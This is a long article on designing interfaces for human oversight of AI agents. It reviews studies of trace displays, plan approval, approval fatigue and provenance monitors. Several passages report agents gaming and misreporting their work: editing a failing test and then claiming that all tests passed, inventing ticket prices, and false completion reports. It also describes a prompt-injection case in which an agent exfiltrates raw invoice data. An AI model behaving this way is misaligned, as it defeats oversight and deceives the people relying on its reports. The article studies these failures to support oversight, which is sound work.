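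Agents' admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. Four of the false reports said that code worked or had passed verification, although it had never run in its final form.

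Agents seem less likely to invent a test run than to claim more than a real one supports. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, confirmed 13 exaggerated claims. But in all 288 steps where the study's software could read the tool calls, the agent had run the tests before its final message.

### Labelling statements as logged, checked or asserted

A display can make these differences visible by giving every statement one of three labels:

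- **Logged:** the harness or another tool recorded the event. An example is "the test command ran at 13:57 and returned no error".
- **Independently checked:** a person or program other than the agent compared the statement with evidence the agent could not alter. The label should include the result, since a check can fail.
- **Asserted:** the only source is text from the model. This covers its reasons, summaries and later explanations, as well as statements of confidence such as "I am 95% sure".

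The harness should assign the labels and use "asserted" unless it has evidence for another label. If the model assigned them, "checked" would itself be only an assertion. The rule follows Hasan and Biswas (cited by Yang and colleagues), who recommend tying status reports to command records, file differences and checks of the system's actual state.

The labels need to apply to claims as small as "All tests passed." *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a search pattern for dates in a log file and tested it. The first run had 32 passes and one failure. The agent decided that the failing test was wrong and the pattern correct. Its next run had 39 passes and no failures, and it reported that all tests passed. A separate grading program then failed the work.

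Something similar could happen at the online shop. Suppose the agent has adapted the shop's code to PostgreSQL and the log contains these events:

- **13:52.** The agent runs the shop's 212 tests. One fails, because it requires an order with no date to stay without one.
- **13:55.** The agent edits this test so that it expects 1 January 1970.
- **13:57.** The agent runs the tests again, and all 212 pass.
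- **14:04.** The agent changes the code that prints invoices.
- **14:10.** The agent stops with the message "All tests passed. The old date test was out of date. The shop's code now works with PostgreSQL."

A green tick beside that message would be misleading, even though the log contains a run in which every test passed. After the agent stops, the harness could make a separate copy of the final code, restore the shop's original tests and run them there. The display could then show:

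| Statement | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 212 tests passed at 13:57 | Logged | The command, its output and its error code |
| The agent changed one of the shop's tests | Logged | The old and new versions of the test |
| The agent changed the code after the last test run | Logged | The edit to the invoice code at 14:04 |
| The final code passes the shop's original tests | Independently checked: failed | The harness's run at 14:12, with 211 passes and one failure |
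| "The old date test was out of date" | Asserted | The agent's message |
| "The shop's code now works with PostgreSQL" | Asserted | The agent's message; the original tests cover part of this claim |

The top line of the card should then read "1 of the shop's 212 original tests fails. The agent changed this test." The owner can then decide whether the old test was wrong, instead of relying on the agent's message.

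Software can produce some of these labels with simple rules. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) counts an agent as having run tests if it called a known testing program or ran a script of checks that changed no project files. Two implementations of the paper's rules nearly agreed on how often agents had run tests (100% and 99.7%), but differed more on how often the last run had passed and the agent had then claimed success (56.3% and 61.3%). A display should therefore link each label to the command and its output, so that a supervisor can see what the rule counted.

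The checks can also be wrong. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for ten repairs that an agent had announced on their own platform and could not confirm four of them in the named files. Two of the four were in other files, and another was in a folder that the check had not covered. The sample is tiny, but it shows why anyone reporting a failed check should say where they searched.

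Some checks require another language model, because simple rules cannot judge every claim in a report. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares a report with the preceding record. It scored 93% on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points more than a simpler prompt to the same model. That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but the checker still makes some errors. The label should name the checker, as in "checked by a second model against the log", so that nobody mistakes its judgement for a test result.

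An agent's reasons will usually keep the label "asserted", but the facts in them may not have to. Suppose the agent explains, "PostgreSQL rejects all-zero dates, so I entered 1 January 1970." A query can confirm that PostgreSQL rejects such dates, and the display can mark that part as checked, but the query can't show that this was why the agent chose the date. A plausible reason may still persuade a reviewer to accept a bad result. The owner can reject the invented date without knowing the agent's real reason, because PostgreSQL would also have accepted a blank field.

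## Laying out reasons and evidence so that reviewers find errors

A reviewer can overlook a mistake even when every line of the trace is true. The shop's agent might accurately report that it invented the dates, but on one line among hundreds. Whether the owner finds that line depends partly on how the display arranges the agent's reasons and evidence.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried several arrangements in three small studies of 12 participants each. All participants were employees of a large technology company and had some experience of agents. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

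### How much would an aquarium pass save?

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to find out how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save on four visits in a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
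|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The most common problem in the aquarium task, seen in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have a separate ticket price. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

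The ten wrong results are joint failures of the person and the agent, so they overstate how often participants noticed nothing wrong. Some saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, then said "I'm just gonna trust it". Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found similar shortcuts among developers, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work.

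### Flowchart, citations or requirements

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of a finished run. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace remained available.

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short text justifies the answer, and clicking an underlined name or action opens the screenshot behind it.
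- **Specification:** a checklist shows the requirements that the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions that affected it. The order of the agent's actions is left out.

Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also reply that they had too little information.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
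|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each summary also had its own three questions, which may explain part of the difference. One wrong answer in the specification set was that no gym beside a Manhattan park offered classes before 7 a.m., which people might doubt whichever summary they saw. One in the flowchart set was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both wrong answers in the citation set, but for only one in each of the other sets.

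Participants ranked the specification slightly ahead of the citations for general use. Eight also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and on average put Magentic-UI's original trace first because of its detail.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot.

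Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

| Measure (average) | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
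| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose by two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but with the new display they were about equally confident in both cases. A team that asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would therefore have missed more of the errors with the new display.

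Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They created the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still received a tick. One participant accepted a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them.

These results are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on wrong answers includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday work. A real product would have to generate the annotations automatically, which could introduce more mistakes.

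### Why a reasonable process hides mistakes

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". This is a natural way to judge a colleague's work, but it tests the plan more than the result.

Suppose the aquarium agent runs twice, reading the child's ticket price from the official website in one run and guessing it in the other. A flowchart might show the same steps for both runs: open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the pass. A reviewer who checks whether these steps make sense will approve both runs, because the only mistake is in the guessed price.

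A summary that leaves out the process can hide a missing step. One participant noticed from the agent's steps that it had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children, as the question required. The same participant explained that an early mistake makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see if a summary changes the order of the steps. Participants using the specification opened the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. One said the context was "very torn apart". Besides the steps, reviewers need the values that each step produced.

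These results seem to conflict with the convoy experiment, where reasons reduced over-reliance. But a reason such as "dense fog" gave operators one fact to check against a message they already had, which a list of sensible steps doesn't do. The closest equivalent in the aquarium task is the assumption that the family lives outside Washington, which a parent could reject immediately. To check the child's ticket price, the parent would need the official price list, so a direct link to it could save more effort than another paragraph of reasons.

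### Longer reasoning and arguments for the answer

Showing more of the model's reasoning might help when a reviewer can't check the answer directly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and could follow the subject, but most could not solve such problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays.

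The acceptance rates below are calculated from the study's pooled figures.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted more answers when they saw the full reasoning, and most of the extra answers they accepted were right. This supports a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Full reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers, however. Only arguments for and against the answer clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers below the answer-only rate, by about six percentage points. Overall accuracy was 60% with either format, so the better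 choice depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one does more harm. For a payment or a database change, wrongly accepting the work will usually be worse than checking it again.

The format of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people short solutions in six formats, some with one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet the plan-first format received the most votes for overall preference.

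Applying these percentages to a long agent run would be a mistake, because the solutions averaged about four steps and participants could read all of them. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats and could compare versions. For one of the three types of problem, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, which makes the overall scores less comparable. The study does show that people may not find the most errors in the format they like best.

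The effect of text length is less certain. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants judged 15 model-written answers to critical-thinking questions. When an answer was wrong, participants had an estimated 25% chance of recognising this if the text was short, 54% if it was medium and 31% if it was long. But even the long texts had at most 150 words, and the confidence intervals overlap. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so differences between the questions could easily have produced the pattern. The result is too weak to support a word limit for a display.

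Links between claims and evidence have had mixed effects too. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched claims in a model's answers about academic papers with supporting evidence. Participants reported trusting the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less. A designer who measured only trust might have expected more careful behaviour than the study found.

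### Explaining a run that has already failed

Explanations look more successful when the reviewer knows that something went wrong. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, collected 32 failed runs of a coding agent and built a system that explains each one with a diagram of the run, an account of the cause and suggested fixes. Ten software developers and ten people in other roles each examined one failure with the raw trace, one with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with the new system.

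| Measure (average) | Raw trace | General-purpose model | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' accuracy about the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Other participants' accuracy about the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers' time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Other participants' time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

These are large gains, but participants were told that the run had failed, which is often the hardest thing to discover. They also read a cause and a fix in the structured explanation before they were asked to name both. The results show that people could understand and use the explanation, but not whether they would have noticed if it was wrong. The system misclassified about one failure in five. Joshi also gives inconsistent figures for planning failures, which make up one case in 32 in a table but 43.8%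 in the discussion.

A larger set of failures could provide better categories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites MAST, a classification of 14 failure types based on 1,642 traces from multi-agent systems. Categories can help a reviewer decide where to look, but they don't establish why a particular run failed. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) states this limit explicitly for its software, which uses fixed rules to find suspicious patterns in coding runs.

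A visual display can help in the same way if the failure produced an error message. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user who wanted an agent to turn a technical comparison into a webpage. The display marked three errors in red. He read them and found that the agent had finished its research but needed permission to write files before it could save the results. An estimated ticket price would cause no error message, so a reviewer looking for red marks would miss it.

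### A template for the agent's report

A structured report could combine the useful parts of these designs. It would start with the answer and anything unresolved, then list five kinds of information.

| Part of the report | What it contains | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | One condition that the result must meet | The agent skipped part of the request |
| Evidence | The value found, with a link to its exact source | The source is wrong or contains a different value |
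| Assumption | A choice the agent made without an instruction, and its effect on the result | The choice does not fit the user's situation |
| Sought and not found | Missing information, where the agent looked and what it did instead | The agent filled a gap with a guess |
| Alternative rejected | Another source, method or result, and the reason for rejecting it | A better option was available |

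Several parts reflect feedback from participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, who praised the assumptions, wanted to know which information the agent had failed to find, and worried that a citation kept them on the path the agent had chosen. The alternatives also give the reviewer some reasons against the answer, an approach that reduced wrong acceptances in the exam study.

No one has tested this template. The closest design is the new display in the third Microsoft study, which did not help participants catch more errors. The template should therefore leave out green ticks, or reserve them for requirements that something other than the agent has checked. Each item also needs a label of "logged", "independently checked" or "asserted", because a neat table can make a model's guesses look official.

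### The aquarium report, filled in

Suppose the agent found an adult ticket price of $40 (an invented figure) but could not find the price for a five-year-old. Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page lists a Family pass at $249 for up to two adults and six children. Its *Plan Your Visit* page states that children aged 4 to 12 pay a reduced price and younger children enter free.

Two adults would pay 4 × 2 × $40 = $320 for four visits. If Y is the price of the five-year-old's ticket, the saving is:

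Saving = $320 + 4Y − $249 = $71 + 4Y

The child's ticket costs less than the adult's $40, so the saving must be between $71 and $231. An agent that guessed $30 would report a saving of $191, which looks more useful but doesn't show the reader that a price was missing. The report could instead begin: "You would save between $71 and $231. I could not find the price for your five-year-old."

| Part of the report | Entry | Effect on the saving |
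|---|---|---|
| Requirement: cost of an annual pass for the family | Evidence: $249 for a Family pass, from the aquarium's membership page | Already included |
| Requirement: cost of four visits with daily tickets | Evidence: $40 per adult, from the ticket calendar; the two-year-old is free. The five-year-old's price is missing | $320 included for adults; child's tickets unknown |
| Assumption: the family lives outside Washington | The request does not include an address. Residents with photo ID have a separate price | Changes by $8 for each $1 difference in the adult price |
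| Assumption: adult tickets cost $40 on all four dates | Prices vary by date and by how early the family books | Changes by $2 for each $1 difference on one visit |
| Sought and not found: ticket price for ages 4–12 | Looked in the ticket calendar and on the visitor page; did not use an estimate | Increases by $4 for each $1 of the child's price |
| Alternative rejected: Dual Plus pass at $199 | Covers two adults and one free guest per visit, but it is unclear whether the family's own child can be the guest | $50 more, if the child qualifies |
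| Alternative rejected: prices on other websites | They may be out of date or include other attractions | Unknown |

The last column helps the reviewer decide what to check first. A $5 error in the child's price would change the answer by $20, while a $5 error in the adult price on every visit would change it by $40. The parents can confirm where they live without opening a screenshot. They might also ask the aquarium about the Dual Plus pass, which the calculation for the Family pass would not show even if it were correct.

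The user also has to decide how to handle dates. According to Seattle Aquarium, booking at least two weeks ahead can save up to 20%, and busy days cost more. Three participants in the first study noticed that prices varied. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price, and one only weekend prices.

An agent's default assumption may depend more on a website's design than on the user. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family were not residents when it looked up prices for the aquarium, where visitors must tick a box to claim the resident price. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. If the agent's report stated where it assumed the family lived, the user could correct the assumption in both cases.

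The harness can confirm some entries from its records, such as whether the agent opened the ticket calendar. It should also save the page, because opening it does not prove the price was missing. The list of assumptions is harder to check, since the agent may not recognise a choice as an assumption. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when a report listed few or no assumptions. A display could encourage this suspicion by labelling an empty list "No assumptions reported" instead of "No assumptions made".

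## Showing plans and the consequences of the next action

If the shop's agent invents a date, the owner can correct it after reading the report, because the old database holds the original order. Other mistakes are permanent, so the owner needs to know what an action will do before the agent takes it. In the SAT model, this information belongs to Level 3, projected outcomes.

Software can project whether a drone with 40% of its battery left will get home. If home is 12 kilometres away and the drone uses 3% per kilometre, it needs 36% and will land with 4% left. If a headwind raises the rate to 3.5%, it needs 42% and will not get home. The calculation works because engineers have measured how wind, speed and distance affect the battery.

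No such formula gives the effect of an arbitrary command on a computer. Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to remove old test accounts from the live database, and the agent proposes a command that deletes 40 customer accounts. The database automatically deletes a customer's orders along with the account, so 96 orders would disappear too. Another program emails customers when their accounts close. Neither the orders nor the emails appear in the command.

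### Substitutes for a flight model

A display can draw on several other sources for its projection, and each would tell the owner something different about this command.

| Source | What the owner would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own forecast | "This removes 40 unused test accounts" | The orders and emails, unless the agent has looked for them |
| Dry run | A list of the 40 accounts | The orders and emails |
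| File diff | The new lines in the agent's clean-up script | Everything that happens when the script runs |
| Sandbox copy | 40 accounts and 96 orders disappear from a copy | The emails, if another system sends them |
| Data lineage | The agent chose the accounts from a list of customers who had not logged in for a year | Whether any of them are real customers, and any step that nobody logged |

The agent can forecast the effect of any command, but the forecast comes from the same model that chose the command. If the agent wrongly assumes that the accounts have no orders, the forecast will repeat the mistake. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen next in a set of command-line tasks, the prediction was correct 69.9% of the time. Training the model to simulate its environment raised this to 78.3%. At the higher rate, five predictions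 in a row would all be correct only 29% of the time if the errors were independent.

A separate program that predicts results, often called a world model, could provide a second opinion. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that predicts a program's output before it runs, but it covers only machine-learning programs. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents tended not to call a world model even when it improved their predictions, so it is safer for the harness to run the check automatically.

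A dry run uses the real software instead of a prediction. Many command-line tools have an option that lists what they would do without doing it. The list covers only the effects the tool's programmers chose to include, and many tools have no such option. A dry run also cannot continue when a later step needs the result of an earlier one. *ShellVis* (2026), which presents a tool for trying out command-line scripts safely, suggests letting the user type in the expected result so that the trial can continue. The rest of the trial depends on the user's guess.

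A file diff shows exactly which lines the agent added or removed, and the user can usually reverse the change. But it shows only the program's text, and the same changed line could delete 40 accounts or 40,000 when it runs. *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, therefore combines diffs with a live preview of the site and a way to run tests before the user accepts the changes.

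Running a command in a sandbox copy lets the supervisor see its actual effects. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the proposed command there and reports the effects to an approver. If the approver allows the command, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state and tells the agent why. Restoring the workspace can't undo a message that has already been sent, so the system turns off network access. It still reports where the command tried to connect and which files the command had read beforehand, but it can't show how the outside system would have responded.

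*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to a flight model, a system called GuardedAct that repairs faults in online services. GuardedAct builds a simplified replica of the services, replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the 60 seconds after a repair. It follows the effects from one service to the next and records changes in speed and error rates. The simulation is possible because GuardedAct works with a fixed set of repairs, and a new kind of repair may require an extension to the simulator. A problem that takes ten minutes to develop would not appear in the 60 seconds simulated.

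Data lineage is a record of which files and results the agent used to produce others. It covers past steps, but it can reveal a consequence that depends on them. In the example, the owner asked to have test accounts removed, and the lineage shows that the agent selected inactive customers instead.

### Approving a plan in advance

Many agents present a plan before they start, which lets the supervisor correct a misunderstanding with little effort. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this. The study assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could check and correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a flight. Three of the initial plans were correct and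 three had faults.

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, the published averages imply that people trusted about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the faulty ones, so their trust was nearly unrelated to whether a plan was correct. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust match plan quality any better.

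This result is slightly too harsh, because a faulty plan could still work. For a credit-card task with an imperfect plan, the agent got the right result in 78% of runs without human involvement. The currency task is a clearer case because its plan never worked unless someone edited it, yet about 85% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so one transaction never took place.

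| Share of runs with a correct result | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped a few people repair the currency plan, but it also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, people who could edit the plan got worse results than those who could not. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and lowered people's confidence in the plans.

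In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who could check its actions had a chance to correct this. Across the study, 235 of 717 runs with a high-quality plan still ended with the wrong result. In nearly half of these, the agent chose the right type of action but filled in a wrong detail, such as a date or an amount.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in current products, so these failure rates are out of date. The currency task still suggests a useful change to plan displays. He et al. propose showing, beside each step of the plan, the action the agent expects to take. The user would then have seen one transaction where there should have been two, without needing to know how the software interprets a plan.

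### When to pause a long run

A supervisor may want to check the work between approving the plan and reading the final report. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model for choosing when to do this. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description and what it had done. In one run, the list of actions included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

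The model estimates how long the whole task will take with each possible schedule of checks. For a given next check, the calculation is roughly:

Expected time = time to check + expected time to find, correct and redo mistakes + expected time for the rest of the task

The expected time spent on mistakes depends on how likely the first error is to occur at each step. In the study's shopping task, the agent took eight steps of about 20 seconds each and got each one right 87.5% of the time. The chance of getting all eight right was therefore 0.875⁸, or about 34%.

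Suppose this agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it has to redo only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the agent redoes two steps in either case, and the extra check has only taken up time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. Extra checks cut average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks. However, six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

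For a repetitive job, these results support a check near the beginning. The shop's agent could stop after copying the first 100 orders, if those include unusual ones, such as orders without a date. Otherwise the owner would approve the sample and the agent would still enter 1970 for missing dates in later orders.

The model accounts only for time, which is an important gap. Resending an email to the right person takes seconds, so the model rates sending it to the wrong person as a minor mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

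### What Anthropic's approval figures show

Many coding agents ask for approval often, sometimes before every command. People who see too many prompts may stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a separate classifier model decides whether to block an action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026.

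A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of the prompts, nearly as many as a user who approved everything without reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. The rejected plans are also hard to interpret. They show that users often want something different, but users can reject sound plans, and He and colleagues found that people readily trusted faulty ones.

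Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

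Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue cannot explain why they refused so few near the start, so reducing the number of prompts would probably not be enough. The testers were also working in an environment created for the study, where they had less to lose than on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong.

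The classifier's 89% is hard to interpret without the share of harmless commands it would also have blocked, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not give that share for this experiment. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

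In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the change's history. The user can judge what the request meant better than a classifier can. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

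Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another model graded the sessions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

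Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt, and experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. The data measure how often people intervened, not whether the timing was right. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

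### A permitted action that breaks an instruction

The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have recognised the dangerous command from its text. Sometimes the text gives no sign of a problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only".
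2. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions. As a result, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file earlier.

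To detect this, the researchers built a monitor that records what the agent reads, writes and shares, without relying on the agent's own account. When the agent creates a file, the monitor applies a simple rule:

Sources of the new file = all the sources of every file that the agent used to make it

The monitor can then trace report.csv to the raw invoice rows. But a legitimate file of totals would come from the same rows, so the monitor also needs information on whether the agent added up the rows or copied them. A person might find it quicker to look at the attachment and see that it contains several hundred individual invoices.

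The researchers used this record in a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The user can open the events that support the statement. The display does not indicate whether the action breaks the instruction, so the user still has to decide.

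Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays.

| Display | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description with the exact file, recipient and other inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
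| The same, with the original instruction and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, but decisions took more than twice as long and people found the work harder. The ledger contains the same facts as the log, so comparing the two tests only the effect of how the facts are arranged.

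That comparison is inconclusive. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the ledger. Signal-detection analysis can help distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to refuse.

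The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for these cases and that a small diagram of the files might work better. Real supervisors would see far fewer violations than these volunteers did, which could make them less careful.

The researchers also tested the monitor without human reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned a result of insufficient evidence for the other six. It raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate actions. When the monitor could block actions automatically, the share of attacked runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. That agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

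The monitor depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. But the volunteers saw only accurate statements from the ledger, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong or incomplete one.

### Which decisions to put to a person

These results are evidence against asking a person to approve every action, and against relying on one approval of the whole plan. A sound plan can still lead to a wrong action. A supervisor's attention is most useful when the decision depends on what they want or when nobody can undo the result.

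| When to ask | Examples from the shop | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan | What to do with orders that have no date; how long the shop can be offline | The options and what each would do to actual orders |
| Early in a repetitive job | Whether the first 100 orders look right | Old and new values, including unusual orders |
| Before an irreversible action | Deleting live accounts, emailing customers, paying a supplier, sending data outside the shop | The measured effects, the owner's instruction and anything the trial could not test |
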